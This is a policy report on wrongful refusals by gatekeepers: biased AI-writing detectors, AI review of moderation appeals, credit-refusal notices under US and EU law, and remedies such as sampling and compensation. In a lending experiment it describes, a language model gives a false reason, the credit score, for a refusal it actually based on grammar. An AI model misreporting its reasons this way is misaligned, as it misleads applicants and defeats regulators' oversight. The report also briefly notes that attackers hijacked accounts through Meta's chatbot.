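Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English test, as AI-written, compared with about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. Many of these detectors looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%, so honest writers could lower their risk of being flagged by using the tool the detectors were supposed to catch.

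The difference changes how likely a flagged essay is to be AI-written. Suppose AI wrote 10% of the essays in each group and the detector catches 90% of those. A flagged essay from the eighth-grade group would be about twice as likely to be AI's work as the pupil's, while one from the non-native group would be about six times as likely to be the writer's own. A teacher who trusted flags equally in both groups would mostly accuse innocent people among the non-native writers.

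Those detectors are now out of date. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The commercial detectors did better, and one of them, Pangram, wrongly flagged no more than 0.5% of human texts while catching nearly all the AI-written ones. But an average across many kinds of text can't show whether the gap for non-native writers has closed without separate false positive rates for those writers.

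Even a detector that wrongly flags only 0.5% of honest essays would flag about 300 a year at a university that checks 60,000. A student who submits 40 honest essays over a degree would have an 18% chance of at least one false accusation if the errors were random. If the errors depend on writing style, most students would never be falsely accused, and a few would be accused repeatedly.

These students have little evidence to offer. A suspended user can point to the post in question, but the text of an essay doesn't prove who wrote it. Saved drafts or a program's record of changes can help, but a student who wrote the essay in one sitting on a borrowed computer may have neither.

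### What AI reviewers could do better

AI could make it affordable to review every appeal. Human review of a million appeals would cost about $10 million under the assumptions used earlier. If a language model could review each one for five cents, the total would be $50,000. Scammers can also use AI to write appeals, so volumes would rise, but at that price Meta could review 100 million appeals for $5 million, half the cost of having humans review one million.

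AI could also use evidence that a reviewer looking at one post would miss. In one of Meta's tests, its AI stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, none of which looks alarming alone. Similar evidence could have helped people like Athenia Rodney, whom Meta banned after hackers seized her accounts. But Meta's AI has also made hacking easier, since the attackers in May got into Instagram accounts through its customer-service chatbot.

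Language models can also explain decisions. Dave Willner, a specialist in online trust and safety, suggested that they could explain policies and enforcement to users, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*. Telling Camille Hanson which post had broken the rules would have let her defend it. But the explanation has to give the real reason for the decision. In the lending experiment described earlier, a model that refused an application because of its grammar gave the credit score as the reason. An applicant who believed that explanation would try to raise their credit score instead of correcting the grammar.

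Speakers of languages that moderators have neglected could gain the most. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The 98% figure doesn't measure accuracy. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025) explains that multilingual models apply patterns learned from languages with plenty of text, especially English, to languages with less. This lets a model read a language it has rarely seen, but jokes and insults in that language may not follow the English pattern.

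Mistakes happen in major languages too. According to Wallace, Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent a "future prisoner" into "future president". The Portuguese words look alike, but any Brazilian reviewer would have known the difference. A moderation system that relied on that translation would have classified an insult as praise.

A model could sort easy cases from hard ones, which would combine the strengths of people and machines. *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that language models are more promising for this sorting, and for giving good explanations, than for making moderation more accurate. People would then judge the hard cases through a procedure closer to a court's, in which users take part. Meta similarly plans to reserve the most complex decisions for people.

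The sorting can also go wrong. If a hacked account posts child abuse images, a model that checks only the images would probably treat it as an easy case and not send it to a person.

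## What would make gatekeepers carry more of the cost?

Lawmakers and regulators can make a gatekeeper care about losses that fall on other people by requiring it to explain or delay refusals, measure its mistakes, or pay for them. Better models alone won't do that. Each remedy also burdens someone, sometimes another weak party.

### Reasons for a refused loan

American lenders already have to explain refusals. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days to tell applicants its decision, and people it refuses have a right to the specific main reasons. Telling them that they missed a qualifying score isn't enough. The act covers business loans as well as consumer ones, so the caterer who wanted a van could ask for reasons too. If the lender relied on a credit report, another law entitles her to a free copy so she can dispute any errors.

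Reasons help a rejected borrower most when the credit file is wrong, for instance because a gas company reported a paid bill as unpaid. They help least when the file is thin, because a 26-year-old rejected for "too little credit history" can't do much about it this year, even if that reason is accurate.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) once interpreted the duty strictly. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered lenders whose models are too complicated to explain, including those that use AI, as the law firm Krieg DeVault notes. The bureau said that a lender that can't give specific and accurate reasons can't use the model. In a second circular, 2023-03, it told lenders not to tick the nearest box on its sample form when the real reason wasn't listed. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, for example, should say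 more than "purchasing history".

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau dropped 67 documents. The bureau said the withdrawals were "not necessarily final" but that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The duty to give specific reasons survives because it is in Regulation B itself. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. A refused applicant can still argue that a vague notice breaks the law, but no longer has current CFPB guidance supporting that argument.

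The bureau then changed other parts of Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. None of the three changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concerns notices. The most important removes disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking rule can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. The bureau had already stopped using this principle and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

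The change matters for the claim about frequency because disparate impact was the part of credit law that could address a gap like the one Blattner and Nelson found. In their study, noisy scores led lenders to refuse more good minority applicants, with no sign that banks held those applicants to a harsher standard. Disparate impact still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and to other loans under many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. The caterer's protection therefore depends more on where she lives than it did before. Greenberg Traurig thinks it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading.

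Notices also do little good if the reasons are false. In the lending experiments described earlier, one language model cited the credit score when only the grammar had changed, and others gave "Other" as the reason. A regulator could catch this by rerunning the application with only the stated reason changed. If the model refuses an applicant for having too much debt, and still refuses when the debt is removed from the application, debt wasn't the reason.

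### Explanations in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

For years, a lender could refuse a borrower because of a credit score that neither the lender nor the agency that calculated it would explain. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a woman who had been refused credit asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and said that the lender had made the decision. The lender couldn't explain the score because it hadn't calculated it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself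 an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the agency has to answer for it in those cases.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the agency had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. One acceptable approach is to explain how different data would have changed the result. A refused borrower might learn, for instance, that the lender put her risk at 14%, above its 12% limit, and that cutting her monthly debt payments from 45% to 38% of her income would have lowered her risk to 11%. If the agency says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against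 the customer's right to an explanation.

The member states may make it easier for lenders to automate decisions. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, an April 2026 working paper from the Council of the EU, describes their compromise text. The text keeps the structure of Article 22 but lets a lender claim that automation is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The GDPR also protects only people, so a charity refused by a lender can't rely on either ruling.

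The AI Act adds duties for systems that assess people's creditworthiness, such as checking training data for bias and providing for human oversight. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, lawmakers moved the start date for these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended law on EUR-Lex also exempts private companies' systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly. A lender could therefore avoid the duties by keeping an old model running, and if Albanesi and Vamossy are right, old models handle thin files worst.

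*Article 86* of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Its original start date was 2 August 2026, but the provisions that define which systems count as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right will probably have little effect before then.

### Do reasons help abusers?

Gatekeepers object that giving reasons for refusals helps abusers learn what to change. Whether that outweighs the benefit depends on how many of the refusals are wrongful. In the example from the start of the report, a platform suspends 9,900 innocent people and 9,000 abusers. Suppose that giving reasons helps half of the innocent people get their accounts back, and that a returning abuser does as much harm as a wrongful suspension. Giving reasons does more good than harm unless over 55% of the abusers use them to get back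 in. When 5% of accounts are abusive, the platform suspends 45,000 abusers and 9,500 innocent people, and the benefit is canceled if 11% of the abusers get back in.

Some reasons are also safer to disclose than others. Gmail's error codes identify missing encryption or DNS records, and a spammer learns nothing from them that Google hasn't published. Telling Camille Hanson which post broke the rules would have revealed the evidence against her, but not how Meta found it. Telling a scammer that the system flags new accounts that message 50 strangers in an hour would let the scammer avoid detection by stopping at 49. A gatekeeper can usually name the rule and the evidence while keeping the detection method secret. This is harder when a ban rests only on technical signals, because disclosing the evidence would reveal the method. An outside reviewer could check those bans by examining the signals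 in confidence, much as the Court of Justice prescribed for trade secrets.

### Thirty days' warning

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation (P2B) protects companies that sell to consumers through online platforms. Under Article 4, a platform that decides to end its whole service to a business must give reasons at least 30 days in advance, so the business has time to appeal, copy its data and tell customers where else to find it. Hanson ran her teaching business from Portugal, so she may have been entitled to this warning if the regulation covers lessons marketed through Instagram. Article 11 also requires platforms to run a free complaints system, unless they have fewer than 50 staff and a small turnover.

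The protection has two large gaps. A platform doesn't have to give 30 days' notice if it can show that the business broke the rules repeatedly, so a shop may get no notice if a filter keeps misreading its photographs and gives it ten strikes. A platform that only suspends a business can wait until the suspension to give its reasons. The business then has time to try to save its account, but it has no income in the meantime.

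The regulation is still in force, but it may not be for long. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Commission proposed repealing it because the Digital Services Act had made some of it redundant. The proposal, part of a package meant to simplify EU technology law, would have kept Articles 4 and 11 until the end of 2032. Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that repeal would cause a legal problem for the Digital Markets Act, which borrows the regulation's definitions.

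In their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands object that businesses would lose the chance to challenge a closure before it takes effect. Complaint systems under the Digital Services Act cover illegal content and alleged breaches of a platform's terms, but not, for example, a technical fault that makes a shop disappear. The four governments report a growing number of complaints about platforms that ignore the P2B rules, without giving figures. They also value the power of national authorities to enforce the regulation, since a Dutch shop can complain to a Dutch regulator instead of depending on the regulator in the country where the platform has its headquarters.

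The April compromise gave them part of what they wanted. It would keep the rules on clear terms, search rankings and favouritism indefinitely, but still end the notice and complaints rules at the start of 2033. It would also delete Articles 12 to 14 as soon as the package takes effect. Those articles make platforms name outside mediators and pay a reasonable share of the cost of mediation. They also let trade associations sue on their members' behalf, which helps businesses that can't afford to sue alone. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, kept the compromise and added a review every three years.

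EU member states agreed their final negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They must now settle the law with the Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Two weeks earlier, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the Parliament's camps as far apart. *Digital Omnibus*, an undated article from the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks in the Parliament had paused after a split in the largest party group.

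Giving sellers notice before shutting them out harms the customers of dishonest ones. A fraudster with 30 days' warning can take orders for 30 more days, which is one reason to allow exceptions.

### Something between access and a ban

A platform can reduce the harm to both honest sellers and customers by restricting an account while it investigates. Suppose it suspects a shop of fraud. Suspending the shop costs an honest owner $125 a day, about what the small designer in the earlier example lost. If the shop is fraudulent, leaving it open costs customers $400 a day. Keeping the shop open but holding its payments until buyers confirm delivery reduces the honest owner's loss to $25 a day and the customers' loss from fraud to $40 a day. The table shows the expected harm per day.

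| Chance that the shop is fraudulent | Full access | Payments held | Suspended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $8 | $25 | $123 |
| 10% | $40 | $27 | $113 |
| 50% | $200 | $33 | $63 |
| 95% | $380 | $39 | $6 |

Holding payments is the best choice when the chance of fraud is between about 6% and 71%, so a platform that can only allow or suspend will do unnecessary harm across that range.

The difference grows while an appeal is pending. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, and in that time an honest shop would lose about $8,100 if suspended and about $1,600 if its payments were held. But if an appeal preserves access, every fraudster will appeal. Over the same period, each fraudster would cost customers another $2,600 with payments held, or $26,000 with full access.

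Temporary penalties help people who never appeal. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspensions, 140 of the 200 innocent people stayed locked out because they either didn't appeal or lost their appeals. If the suspensions had ended after 30 days, all 140 would have returned, along with nearly 800 rule-breakers. Letting spammers return may be tolerable, since the platform can catch them again, but letting people who threaten journalists return is not.

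A deadline for deciding appeals shifts more of the burden of delay onto the gatekeeper. If accounts reopen automatically after 14 days without a decision, the platform bears the consequences of understaffing its appeals team. The Brazilian court went much further when it ordered human review within two hours, but its order covered only two presidential campaigns. If the same rule covered everyone, scammers could flood the reviewers with appeals and get their accounts reopened by default. A platform would need to be able to pause the deadline when people abused the process, and an outside party would have to check how often it did so.

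### Letting a few through

None of these remedies measures how often a gatekeeper is wrong. The most direct way to find out is to pick some refusals at random, let those parties in, and watch what they do.

Suppose a mailbox provider blocks a million messages in a month and recipients want 10% of them, though nobody knows that yet. The provider delivers a random sample of the blocked messages to the inbox and asks the recipients whether they wanted them. The margin of error below is the range that would contain the true figure about 95% of the time.

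| Blocked messages delivered | Spam delivered | Estimate of the wrongful share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90 | 10%, give or take 5.9 points |
| 400 | 360 | 10%, give or take 2.9 points |
| 1,600 | 1,440 | 10%, give or take 1.5 points |
| 6,400 | 5,760 | 10%, give or take 0.7 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many messages and lets in four times as much spam, so it makes sense to stop early. At ten seconds each, the 360 unwanted messages in the second row would waste an hour of recipients' time in total. The provider should let through a fixed number of messages, not a percentage, because letting through one in a thousand would deliver 200,000 messages from a spammer who sends 200 million. It should also leave out messages with known malware, although the estimate then covers only the rest.

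Sampling could settle the question about small and large senders that the published figures leave open. Suppose the provider blocks 50,000 messages from small senders and delivers 900,000 wanted ones. For large senders, it blocks 20,000 messages and delivers 1,950,000 wanted ones. It then samples 400 blocked messages from each group and finds that 10% of those from small senders and 20% of those from large senders were wanted.

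That means about 5,000 wrongly blocked messages from small senders and 4,000 from large ones, or false positive rates of about 0.55% and 0.2%. Allowing for the margins of error, the rate would be at least 0.39% for small senders and at most 0.25% for large ones. Small senders would lose wanted mail more than twice as often, although a smaller share of their blocked mail was wanted. The exercise would have delivered 680 unwanted messages in total.

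Lenders can do the same with small loans. On the figures used earlier, where a quarter of such borrowers default and the lender loses an average of about $69 per loan, 400 loans of $500 would cost $27,500. The lender could then estimate the share that repay to within about four percentage points. If it turned down 50,000 people that year, the cost would be 55 cents per refusal. It could reduce the cost by concentrating on applicants who narrowly missed its cutoff, since they are safer and their results are the most useful for setting the cutoff. If it accepted one in ten of them and one in a hundred of the others, it would have to give each loan in the second group ten times the weight when estimating the overall repayment rate.

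The lender would be lending to those borrowers expecting many of them to default, and a hundred would. It could forgive their debts and keep the defaults off their credit records, which would protect them but might encourage some not to pay. Since each lender would rather another went first, a regulator might have to require all of them to take part.

Special programmes for disadvantaged groups also showed lenders who would repay, but the 2026 changes to Regulation B make them harder to run. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that the new rule practically ends them for profit-making lenders. Choosing at random from everyone below the cutoff shouldn't need the permission those programmes relied on, because it doesn't select by race or sex.

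Random admission would be indefensible for people banned over child abuse. If 10% of those bans were wrongful, 400 readmitted people would include 360 offenders. At the earlier figures of 900 units of harm for each missed case of child abuse and 90 for each wrongful ban with an accusation, readmitting them would cause 324,000 units of harm and prevent 3,600. If 92% were wrongful, as in the table at the start of the report, the same experiment would do slightly more good than harm, but no platform could know that before trying it.

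A platform can check these bans without reopening any accounts, because the photographs that led to them already exist. Independent experts could examine 400 randomly chosen bans for $8,000, if each took 20 minutes and the experts charged $60 an hour. They would need the login records as well as the images, to spot hacked accounts like Athenia Rodney's.

### Paying for mistakes

EU platforms already pay a fee when a user takes a dispute to an outside body, whoever wins. The fee works as a rough charge for wrongful suspensions, because innocent people are more likely to appeal. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 suspensions are wrongful, and 100 of the innocent people and 50 of the rule-breakers appeal. If each case costs the platform $100, a wrongful suspension costs it $50 on average and a justified one $6.25.

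If the platform paid only when it lost, the averages would be $30 and about 60 cents. That would target mistakes much better and answer the platforms' complaint about paying for hopeless cases. But a dispute body that earned money only when users won would have a reason to favor users. A fund could pay the body the same amount for every case and then recover the money from platforms that lose.

Compensation would go directly to the people wrongly refused and would also raise the gatekeeper's threshold for refusing someone. In the earlier example, a wrongful refusal costs the gatekeeper 1 and missed abuse costs it 9, so its threshold is a 10% chance of abuse. If it must also pay 4 in compensation for each wrongful refusal, the cost of each one rises to 5 and the threshold rises to 5 / (5 + 9), or about 36%.

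| Payment per wrongful refusal | Gatekeeper's cost | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 5 | 36% |
| 8 | 9 | 50% |

Without compensation, the gatekeeper refused all 100 applicants who each had a 20% chance of being abusive. If it had to pay 4 in compensation for each refusal, refusing them would cost 400 and admitting them would cost 180, so it would admit them.

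This arithmetic holds only if every wrongly refused person is paid. If only 30% prove their case, as in the appeals example, a payment of 4 costs the gatekeeper 1.2 on average, and the threshold rises only to 20%. A court could compensate for this by awarding 13 for each proven mistake, but successful claimants would then get more than they lost, and rule-breakers would have a stronger reason to claim compensation.

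Claims could also widen the gap between strong and weak parties. Suppose the payment is 8, and half of wrongly refused companies with lawyers collect it, but only a tenth of wrongly refused volunteers do. A gatekeeper that can tell them apart will refuse companies above a risk of 36% and volunteers above 17%. Both thresholds are higher than before, so volunteers gain too, but a volunteer with a 25% risk is still refused while a company with the same risk gets in.

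A regulator could instead estimate the number of wrongful refusals from a random sample and charge the gatekeeper for all of them, whether or not anyone complains. In the mail example, that would be 5,000 messages from small senders. Most of the people affected would get nothing, because nobody would know who they were, but the gatekeeper would have the same reason to be careful with each of them. In lending, this may be the only workable method, since a refused applicant can't prove that they would have repaid.

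Existing law falls far short of this. An American who sues under ECOA can recover actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, but only if the lender discriminated or broke another rule, such as the duty to give reasons. Compensation under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act also requires a breach. A lender that honestly misjudges a good borrower and properly explains its decision owes the borrower nothing in either the US or the EU.

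Making gatekeepers pay for wrongful refusals can also do harm if they bear too little of the cost of missed abuse. If a gatekeeper ignores most of the harm from both kinds of mistake, so that each costs it only 1, its threshold of 50% is already correct. Adding a payment of 4 for each wrongful refusal raises the threshold to 5 / (5 + 1), or 83%, and scam victims bear the losses from the extra leniency. Meta's 95% rule for advertisers suggests that this isn't unlikely. Lawmakers who charge for one kind of mistake need to check what the gatekeeper already pays for the other.

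### Customers who are no longer worth serving

Gatekeepers can avoid paying for wrongful refusals by dealing less with people they might have to refuse. If a platform wrongly suspends 1% of its users each year and owes each of them $500, it pays an average of $5 per user. Someone who brings in $60 a year is still worth serving, but someone who brings in $3 isn't, unless the platform cuts its error rate for such users below 0.6%. It might do that, charge them a fee, or leave the country. Smaller payments to less profitable users would keep them on the platform but give it less reason to treat them carefully.

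Brazil's limits on election ads led Meta to shut out some charities' ads before the runoff. Liability for wrongful refusals wasn't the cause, but the case shows how a company may drop a small group of customers when that is easier than checking them individually.

A lender can avoid these costs even more simply by discouraging people from applying. Someone who never applies is not refused, given reasons or included in a random sample. American law has long limited discriminatory discouragement, but according to NCLC, the July 2026 rule weakened that protection. Any payment scheme would therefore need to track who applies as well as who is accepted.

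### Who can afford to comply?

Most of these remedies have fixed costs, which are hardest for small gatekeepers to cover. The audit described earlier, which compared human and AI removals, came to about $32,000 per language. That is negligible for a platform with a billion users, but for a forum with 50,000 it is 64 cents per user, possibly more than the forum earns from each of them. If such forums close, their users end up on the largest platforms, where a wrongful ban does the most damage because there are fewer alternatives.

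Lawmakers usually respond with exemptions for small companies, such as the one in the P2B complaints rule. The AI Act similarly lets smaller companies meet some of its quality-management requirements in a simplified way. These exemptions can hurt people whom a small gatekeeper wrongly refuses. But those people may find it easier to reach a human there, as LWN did when MXroute blocked its mail, and easier to go elsewhere if they can't.

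The duty could instead fall on the companies that supply blocklists and scores, such as Spamhaus and FICO. One audit of a shared blocklist or score would cover thousands of gatekeepers that couldn't afford their own audits. The *SCHUFA* ruling partly does this by making the credit agency responsible for a score that lenders rely on heavily. The AI Act's right to an explanation instead binds the lender that uses the system, and a small lender may know no more about how the score works than the applicant does.
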